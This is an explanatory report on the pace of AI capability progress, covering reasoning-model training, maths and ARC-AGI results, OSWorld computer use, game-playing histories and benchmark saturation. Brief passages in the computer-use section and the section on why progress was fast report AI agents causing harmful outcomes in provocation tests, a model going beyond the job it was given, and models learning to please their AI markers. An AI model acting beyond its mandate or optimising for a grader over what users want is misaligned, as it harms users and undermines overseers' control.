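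OpenAI kept the details of its method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account in January 2025, when it released its R1 model with downloadable weights and a paper. The core of its training works like this:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a coding task with tests.
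2. It writes a group of separate attempts, for example 16, each with its own reasoning.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training procedure compares each reward with the rest of the group by computing *A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
5. It adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive *A* become more likely and attempts with a negative *A* less likely.

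Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally, and problems near the limit of its ability. Nobody has to write solutions or mark answers, so a laboratory can run it on millions of attempts.

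DeepSeek first tried this on a pretrained model without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model began to write longer answers and recheck its steps. R1, which had some further training, scored 79.8%, about the same as o1. Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, which has risen faster since o1, puts R1 above o1-preview and below the full o1. So DeepSeek had passed o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, just over four months after its release.

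### From competitions to research mathematics

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, three months after o1-preview, and released it the following April. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score that Bengio and colleagues list among the main developments of the year. The olympiad was a harder test than the AIME in one important respect, because a proof has no final number for a program to compare with an answer key.

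A version of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, could already write gold-medal programs for programming contests, but it could not identify which of its programs those were. OpenAI entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, and it scored 213 points, ranking in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

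In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning" (May 2026). By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any one link is cut, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice.

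In September, OpenAI published two results on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that limit to 240. GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. The model also improved a term that had not changed for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

OpenAI had this kind of research in mind from the start. On the day o1-preview came out, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company wanted later versions to think for days or weeks, and he asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (quoted in *o1*, 2024).

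Famous proofs are poor evidence of how often models succeed, because laboratories announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail to solve. A fixed set of problems avoids this bias. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. Between two and ten people tried each task, so the human score of 100% is a panel's combined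 result, and a typical person would score lower.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is.

| When | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | All leading models | – | Under 1% | – |
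| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues (May 2025), and the Opus 4.5 score comes from ARC Prize. The Decoder reported the scores at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's November figures in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

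The last two columns give separate scores for the standard and adapted set-ups because of a dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI complained that the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported, and has since published both scores. The adapted score is closer to what a paying customer gets, but only the standard score can be compared with results from March. The best standard score rose from under 1% to 70.3% in about eight months. The rise was sudden, since GPT-5.5, released in April, still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

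ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games and counted their moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model, in the adapted set-up, used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It had expected that people would still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games. ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence, since the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals.

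Some of the rise on these tests may come from tuning systems to them. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argued this in December 2025, after the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks by adjusting the prompts and code around GPT-5.2. ARC Prize bases its official scores on tasks it doesn't publish, which rules out simple memorising but doesn't stop developers from training on similar puzzles.

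The ability also soon needed little computing power. ARC Prize runs a yearly contest in which programs work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a single graphics card and nine hours of running time. The entry saved confirmed rules, reusable scripts and rejected guesses in files, and Frieder credits the result to many small design choices.

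### Computer use after October 2024

OSWorld has 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The human score of 72.4% came from computer-science students who did not know the tasks or programs in advance, so it is a modest standard for an office worker who uses the software every day.

| When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
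| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

Greverse, a technology site, lists the scores for the early Claude models and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 passed the human figure by 0.3 points, a month before GPT-5.4 passed it. The Opus 4.5 score is from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, the Opus 4.8 score is from gentic.news, and the two August scores are from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The share of tasks that the best system failed fell from 27% to 10% between February and August 2026, so progress did not slow at the human level.

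These numbers are less exact than they look. In July 2025, the OSWorld team fixed more than 300 faults in the test's tasks, some of which may have lowered earlier scores. Scores also depend heavily on the surrounding software. Greverse lists GPT-5.2 at 38.2%, while Wizwand lists it at 8.6%.

Tasks in the newer OSWorld 2.0 are closer to a day's work. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and an AI system needs an average of 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 on the old test. Most published results give partial credit. By this measure, GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in September on the tasks that work offline. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation.

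Scores fall sharply when only completed tasks count. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without, on a version of the tasks that Anthropic had modified. An agent from Simular drops from 73.0% to 28.25%, at $15.70 per task. Task length alone could account for much of the gap between the two tests. If an agent got each action right 99.7% of the time and could never undo a mistake, it would finish about 91% of tasks with 30 actions and 38% of tasks with 318. Real agents undo some mistakes, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still named recovery from basic errors in long workflows as a weakness.

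Agents can also do harm while completing a task. OpenAI tested several models without the usual safeguards on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome in 22.0% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. With an automatic reviewer checking its actions, Sol's rate dropped to 4.3%. OpenAI ran the test privately and was comparing its own models with a rival's, so the drop from Sol to Astra is better evidence than the ranking against Claude.

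Some failures come from misunderstanding the request. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra excellent at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what a user wants, and says it often goes beyond the job it was given. He reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports users' complaints alongside the model's perfect ARC-AGI-3 score.

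### How the lags compare

For reasoning, the choice between the 2022 prompts and o1-preview changes every interval by 32 months.

| Standard | Date met | Since January 2022 | Since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring above PhD-level experts on GPQA, a set of science questions | September 2024 | 2 years 8 months | None |
| An open model equal to o1 on the AIME | January 2025 | 3 years | 4 months |
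| A gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 3 years 6 months | 10 months |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | 4 years 4 months | 20 months |

Reasoning reached Olympiad gold more than four times as fast as in-context learning came to match fine-tuning if we count reasoning from 2024, but the two took about the same time if we count it from 2022. This similarity is loose because Olympiad gold and matching fine-tuning are different standards, but it removes most of the reason to think that newer abilities mature faster.

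The earlier date fits the definition of a first demonstration better, because models in 2022 could already solve problems in steps well enough to triple a score. A better way to train the ability appeared in September 2024. The later date suits forecasting how fast progress runs once laboratories have a training method that works. It leaves out the time spent finding that method, so a forecaster who applies ten months to an ability that still lacks one will predict too early a date.

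Computer use has the same problem. In 2017, Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues published *World of Bits*, in which they trained programs to operate simple web pages with a mouse and keyboard. If we count from that paper, AI took almost nine years to reach the human score on OSWorld.

### Why progress was fast once it began

One explanation for the fast progress of reasoning models is that laboratories had already built large clusters for pretraining, and the first reasoning models used only a small part of that capacity for reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, o3 took about ten times as much training computation as o1, which had come out only four months earlier. A laboratory can make such jumps only until reinforcement learning uses all of its computing capacity. Spare capacity also cannot fully explain the progress, because the same computing power was available for learning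 from documents, and longer reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score on *CL-bench*, which tests that skill, by only 2.5 points.

Copying by rivals spread reasoning quickly, but there is less evidence that it moved the best models forward. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen reasoning models that set a new high on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026. Some of what looks like copying was probably parallel work. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as something many leading laboratories had long wanted. Within hours of o1's release, van Doorn (2024) opened a discussion of it on a forum for theorem-proving software, where the researcher Jason Rute noted how much the approach resembled existing methods for formal proofs. In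 computer use, the lead changed hands, and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 passed the human score on OSWorld in the spring of 2026, soon after GPT-5.4. Competition may have made every laboratory work faster, but no one has measured how much faster.

Spending on training tasks is a likely cause of the improvement in computer use in particular. Anthropic trained its first version on only a few simple programs, so there was much more software it could add to training. In September 2025, The Information reported that the company's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces and other training environments. Claude's OSWorld score rose by 44 points between February 2025 and February 2026, around the time such spending was growing. The evidence for a link is almost entirely this timing, because the laboratories do not publish what they spent or what each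 purchase achieved.

Automatic checking is the best-supported explanation, because it separates the benchmarks where progress was fast from the one where it was slow. A program can mark an AIME answer, see whether a player has won an ARC-AGI-3 game, or inspect the file that an OSWorld task should have changed. A *CL-bench* answer needs a grader to judge about seventeen separate requirements. The pattern appeared at o1's launch, when human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis but not for some writing tasks. Two years later, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, expected GPT-6 Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems on open-ended work.

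The gold medals of 2025 show that the boundary can move, since no simple program can mark an Olympiad proof written in ordinary language. One way past it is to have another AI model do the marking, which extends the method to essays, legal drafts and the requirements in a document. The drawback is that the trained model learns to produce whatever its marker rates highly. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this, whether or not the output is what the user wanted.

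## How long AI took to pass from beginner to better than the best humans

Programmers have worked on chess and draughts since the 1950s, so games offer a much longer record of progress than reasoning models and computer-using agents, which have existed for only a few years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological progress to inform forecasts about AI, used games and a few other tasks to measure how long machines took to go from human beginner level to the level of the best humans.

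Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that ordinary people and Einstein are close together on any scale that also includes mice, so AI that reaches the ordinary human level should reach Einstein's soon afterwards. Little time would then pass between AI that can do ordinary work and AI that outperforms every scientist. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes this with a short list of cases, mostly board games, in which machines took decades to pass from beginner to better than the best humans.

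### The method, worked through for chess

The researchers choose one standard for a beginner and another for the best humans, then find the first system to meet each. The crossing time is the difference between two refinement lags:

*t*(*S*_top) − *t*(*S*_beginner) = *L*(*S*_top) − *L*(*S*_beginner).

The date of the first demonstration cancels out, which removes one source of dispute, but the result still depends on both standards.

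Elo ratings provide a convenient scale for chess strength. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800 and the highest human rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

AI Impacts dates the start of the period for chess to 1957. A chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec puts a machine at about 800 points that year, probably the Bernstein program, the first complete chess program. Moravec gave no source for the rating, and another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1000 points around 1950. AI Impacts chose the later date partly because it shortens the time AI took to pass from beginner to better than the best humans, which counts against the group's own conclusion.

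IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not prove that a program is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006 as the end point, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 points on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above Kasparov's 2851, the human record at the time. By this standard, AI took 49 years to go from beginner to better than the best humans. It would have taken 40 if the end point were Deep Blue's victory.

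Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which gives it an expected score of about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. Programs gained about 43 rating points a year while they were within the human range and about 47 a year after that. (The page's summary counts 11 years of superhuman progress, but its dates give 14.) The comparison is rough because the Swedish list rates programs mainly by their games against each other, but it shows no sign that progress slowed or sped up at the level of the best human.

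### Results for other tasks

The table gives the AI Impacts results, plus one for limit poker, in which bet sizes are fixed. The poker result comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that followed the same template.

| Task | Lower standard met | Upper standard met | Years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006, Rybka | About 49 | No source for the 1957 rating |
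| Go | Before 1987 | 2017, AlphaGo | More than 30 | Early ratings are informed guesses |
| English draughts | About 1956, Samuel's program | 1994, Chinook | About 38, at least 33 | Chinook never beat the best player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, AlphaStar | About 20 | Ends at professional level |
| Limit poker | 1997, Loki | 2015, Cepheus | 18 | Starts above average |
| ImageNet pictures | 2012, AlexNet | 2015, ResNet | 3 | Very few people tested |
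| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996 | 2016, Google | 20 | Starts near expert level |

Go programs took thirty years to pass from beginner to better than the best humans. They spent most of that time at amateur level, then passed all the professionals in under two years, after DeepMind combined neural networks with reinforcement learning. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the best program in 1997 beat an 11-year-old, but only with a head start of 11 stones. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, ends the thirty years with AlphaGo's later victory over Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

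The evidence for when draughts programs reached beginner level and when they passed the best humans is weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner level to Arthur Samuel's televised demonstration in 1956, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose when shareholders saw the program. Chinook became champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and built a program that Geller (2007), in *Checkmate for checkers*, called unbeatable. Draughts programs therefore reached a limit to their progress above human level, which chess programs have not.

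StarCraft is a video game in which players command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, starts the period in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. He ends it when DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 at the sequel, StarCraft II, so the two dates belong to different games. He labels this end "superhuman" in his table but describes it only as high professional level in his text. The next year AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, still below the best, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Many observers also objected that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more precisely than any person can, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly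 agreed.

The estimate that AI quickly crossed the range of human performance on ImageNet rests on very few people. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a system gets five guesses at what each one shows. Five untrained people tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median error rate was 19%. The trained standard of 5.1% came from one person who had practised the categories and then labelled 1,500 pictures. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, and ResNet had one of 4.5% in 2015. Because the trained person labelled only 1,500 pictures, the gap between that person and ResNet could be due to chance. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* used different standards for ImageNet and found that the crossing took four years, from 2013 to 2017.

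Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compared programs with eye doctors on sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they clear. The doctors averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A 1996 program reached 88.4% and 83.5%, so it caught more disease than the doctors but raised more false alarms. In 2016 a Google program matched eight eye doctors. Johnson calls this interval "around ten years", but the dates are twenty years apart. The interval also covers only the last stage before expert level, so it should not be averaged with the chess figure.

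Even after such programs matched experts in one study, they were not dependable in general. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from US veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

### From slow skills to general ability

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) applied early versions of these histories to general AI. Chess programs had taken about four decades to cross the human range and backgammon programs about two, while machine translation and automated driving seemed to be crossing it gradually. She argued that if narrow skills usually cross that range slowly, general AI should also take some time to get from the least demanding paid work to AI research. She thought that combining many skills that cross at different times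 would not make the whole crossing much faster, and she saw no clear reason why a more general method should improve faster than a narrow one.

Grace raised two objections herself. Hardware may have driven most of the progress in games, while better algorithms or more training data might drive general AI. Human thinking might also gain far more from extra computing power than chess programs do. Those programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled in power. For people, she made a rough estimate from brain size:

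1. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling is about 7 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
2. Brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence, so a doubling would raise intelligence by about 2 standard deviations.
3. In chess, that might be worth 300 Elo points.

The time hardware alone would have needed depends heavily on how many points each doubling adds. Rybka was about 2,100 points above the 1957 program. At 30 to 60 points per doubling, hardware alone would have needed 35 to 70 doublings, or 70 to 140 years at one doubling every two years. The crossing took 49 years, so better software must have accounted for much of the gain. At 300 points per doubling, seven doublings would have been enough, taking 14 years. Grace called each correlation in her estimate problematic. The largest extrapolation is from small differences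 between people to a brain twice the normal size, which nobody has observed.

The choice of tasks could also bias the result. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex post pointed out that people hold contests only where either side could win, so nobody stages one between a person and a computer at compiling spreadsheets. Grace had noted that machines crossed the range quickly in arithmetic and some easy board games. Researchers worked on chess and Go for decades because they were hard, so a list of famous contests overrepresents slow crossings. But the list also leaves out skills such as handling objects, in which AI Impacts judged robots to be still at the low end of the human range. Including those unfinished cases would make the typical crossing longer.

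The early programs also had tiny budgets. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time, and Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program for his thesis. Each program played one game, and improvements in chess did little for draughts. A laboratory can now spend billions of dollars on a language model that improves at many tasks together. A forecaster who applies the 49 years that chess took to such a model assumes that neither difference affects the pace of progress.

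Slate Star Codex accepted that AI had been slow to cross the human range and considered why. One possible explanation is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that only their average falls in the human range. Another is that the range really is enormous, because humans are so far beyond other animals that even a small fraction of that distance is large. AI Impacts is more cautious about using the variation between people to infer how hard it is to build a better mind. Harmful mutations would make some people perform worse than others whether that was easy or hard, just as breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse without showing how to improve it.

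### Language models since 2020

Competitive programming allows a comparison with chess. In July 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 solved none of 164 short programming exercises, while Codex, a version they had trained on computer code, solved 28.8% at the first attempt, a reasonable beginner standard. By 2024 OpenAI's o1-based system ranked near the middle of the field at the International Olympiad in Informatics, which draws some of the best young programmers in the world. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that a language model system called Ultra-CC scored 535.4 points in the same contest in August 2026. The best human score was Xu Qiwen's 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

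AI went from beginner to better than the best humans in about five years, a tenth as long as in chess. Ultra-CC competed live, under the same time limits and internet restrictions as the contestants. When its developers later ran their standard method on the problems, it averaged 521.72, and only its weakest runs scored below Xu. Progress in school mathematics was similar. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad a year after AI first reached gold-medal scores there. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

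Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's performance by about 1.2 standard deviations within the human distribution. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, which are measured by how much more power the old methods would have needed for the same result. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams such as the LSAT. In competitive programming and on the AIME, o1 did about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 did better than o1 by about the same amount.

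The essay also estimates that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median, so at those rates AI would go from the median to the top in roughly three and a half years. The essay describes the error bars on this estimate as huge and predicts slower progress near the top, because AI has been slow to cross that part of the range in the past. Go is a clear exception, since AlphaGo passed the professionals faster than earlier programs had passed the amateurs.

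These fast cases are in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warned in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Results can also vary widely within one field. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), the average human contestant scored 37 to 38 out of 100 on each of three informatics problems, while an AI solver averaged 25 on one and 67 on another. The people and the solver worked under different conditions, but that would not explain why the solver's standing relative to the contestants changed so much between problems.

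Grace's argument about combining skills is therefore still somewhat persuasive. In 2026, AI passed the best young programmers while the best models still failed most *CL-bench* tasks, which require learning from an unfamiliar document. The crossing from beginner to better than the best humans across all skills begins when AI reaches beginner level in the easiest skills and ends when it passes the best humans in the hardest, so it can take much longer than the crossing in any one skill. Tom Davidson's forecast, reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, covers part of this longer period. He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

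### Earlier technologies

Inventions outside AI have also had weak first demonstrations. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, concluded that the first version of a new technology is almost always of very little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a message about as long as two tweets and failed completely after three weeks. The first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient.

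He attributes this to how inventors work. To make a device do something new, they improve the one or two qualities it most needs and sacrifice the rest. A team that wanted to fly a First World War bomber across the Atlantic had to increase its range but could give up its ability to carry bombs. The first version therefore leaves many easy improvements undone, which helps explain why progress often speeds up afterwards.

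| Measure | Before the new technology | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed across the Atlantic | Doubled in about 300 years under sail | Doubled in about 50 years with steam, then twice in under 40 with aircraft |
| Telecommunications (bandwidth × distance) | Doubled every 6 years | Doubled every 2 years with fibre optics |
| Brightest artificial light | Doubled about every 10 years | Doubled every 6 months for over 15 years with lasers |
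| Energy per mass of explosive | Rose 20% in the century before 1945 | By 1960, 1,000 times that of the first nuclear weapon |

Korzekwa regards the speed-up as a less reliable pattern than the poor first version. Computer hardware improved remarkably smoothly through several changes of technology, and one smooth curve can fit the whole history of telecommunications, including fibre optics. The first nuclear weapon was an exception to the pattern of poor first versions, because it was devastating. Its builders worked in secret with extremely scarce materials and needed a usable weapon quickly, so they solved many practical problems before the first test. Korzekwa infers that a multi-billion-dollar government project could likewise produce an AI capability that is already powerful in its first version.

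The sample is too selective to show how often either pattern holds. Most of the cases came from an AI Impacts search for abrupt jumps in technology, which relied on public suggestions and favoured inventions with a clear measure of progress. Korzekwa did not count how many technologies fit, and he put the chance that at least one of his claims is mostly wrong at roughly 50%. His cases also don't show a typical lag between invention and refinement. Surgeons used lasers on eyes within 18 months of the first laser, but disagreement and scepticism among scientists delayed penicillin by about ten years.

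The patterns are also difficult to apply to AI. Korzekwa left out records for the tallest buildings and largest ships because they mostly depended on someone being willing to pay for a bigger version of a known design. GPT-3 was largely a bigger GPT-2, so it arguably should be left out for the same reason. The reinforcement learning that produced o1 was a new method for language models and fits his sample better, and progress after it was faster.

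## What benchmark series show about the pace of refinement

Chess, in-context learning and computer use each supply a few intervals, whose lengths depend on which dates a forecaster picks. Benchmarks supply far more data, because researchers have recorded the scores of hundreds of models on dozens of tests. These scores show how fast abilities usually improve and whether the pace has changed. But most tests stop being informative within a few years, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much better one system is than another.

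### How soon tests stop telling models apart

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but low, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread them out again. Matching human performance does not count as saturation. On OSWorld, for instance, scores kept rising well after the best models passed the human score.

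To measure saturation, the study takes the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅, and divides the gap by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and *S* = exp(−*R*²).

An *S* near 1 means chance could easily explain the gap. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an *S* of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those had at least 0.9.

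"Nearly half" is a rough figure because it depends on how the study calculates the standard error. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test with 10,000 questions. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, in this case 100, instead of the number itself. The standard error is then 4.4 points and *S* is 0.82, so the test counts as saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.44 points and *S* almost zero. When the researchers used the full numbers, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index also measures only the gap between models, so some of the 29 may have stagnated at low scores.

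Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with more questions were less so. The effect of size is partly built into the saturation formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice did not reduce saturation either. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

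A benchmark's age had little effect on whether it was saturated. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks therefore became saturated within two years of release. The figure for older benchmarks is probably too low, because the study required an up-to-date list of scores, and a benchmark that saturated in 2020 and fell out of use would seldom have one. The study also looked at benchmarks at a single point in time, so it does not show when each one saturated.

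### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A test cannot measure progress between models that all score near zero or near the maximum. GPT-2 and its predecessor, for example, would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by linking tests. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models took both tests, or if a longer chain of models and tests connects them.

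Their method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model's score rises with its capability along a logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A much weaker one scores close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope is steep if the tasks are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

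Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their procedure did not use the models' release dates or training compute, so it did not assume the steady rise they found in the capability of the best models over time.

The curve also gives a formula for refinement lag. A model reaches score *p* when *a*(*C* − *D*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). That is −2.197 at 10% and +2.197 at 90%, so capability has to rise by 4.39/*a* to get from one to the other. If it grows by *g* points a year, the time needed is

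*T* = 4.39 / (*a* × *g*).

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method to current data and rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 among reasoning models. The table applies both rates to a benchmark on which going from 10% to 90% takes a gain of 20 index points.

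| Rise in score | Index points needed | At 6 points a year | At 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 10.9 | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 10% to 90% | 20 | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 90% to 99% | 10.9 | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |

Dating the first demonstration from a score of 1% instead of 10% therefore makes the lag to 90% about one and a half times as long. Going from 90% to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to 10%, even if capability grows steadily throughout. If a test's tasks are all about equally hard, scores can rise from near 0% to near 100% in months without any change in the underlying pace of progress. This may explain part of the sudden rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

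### How firm the index is

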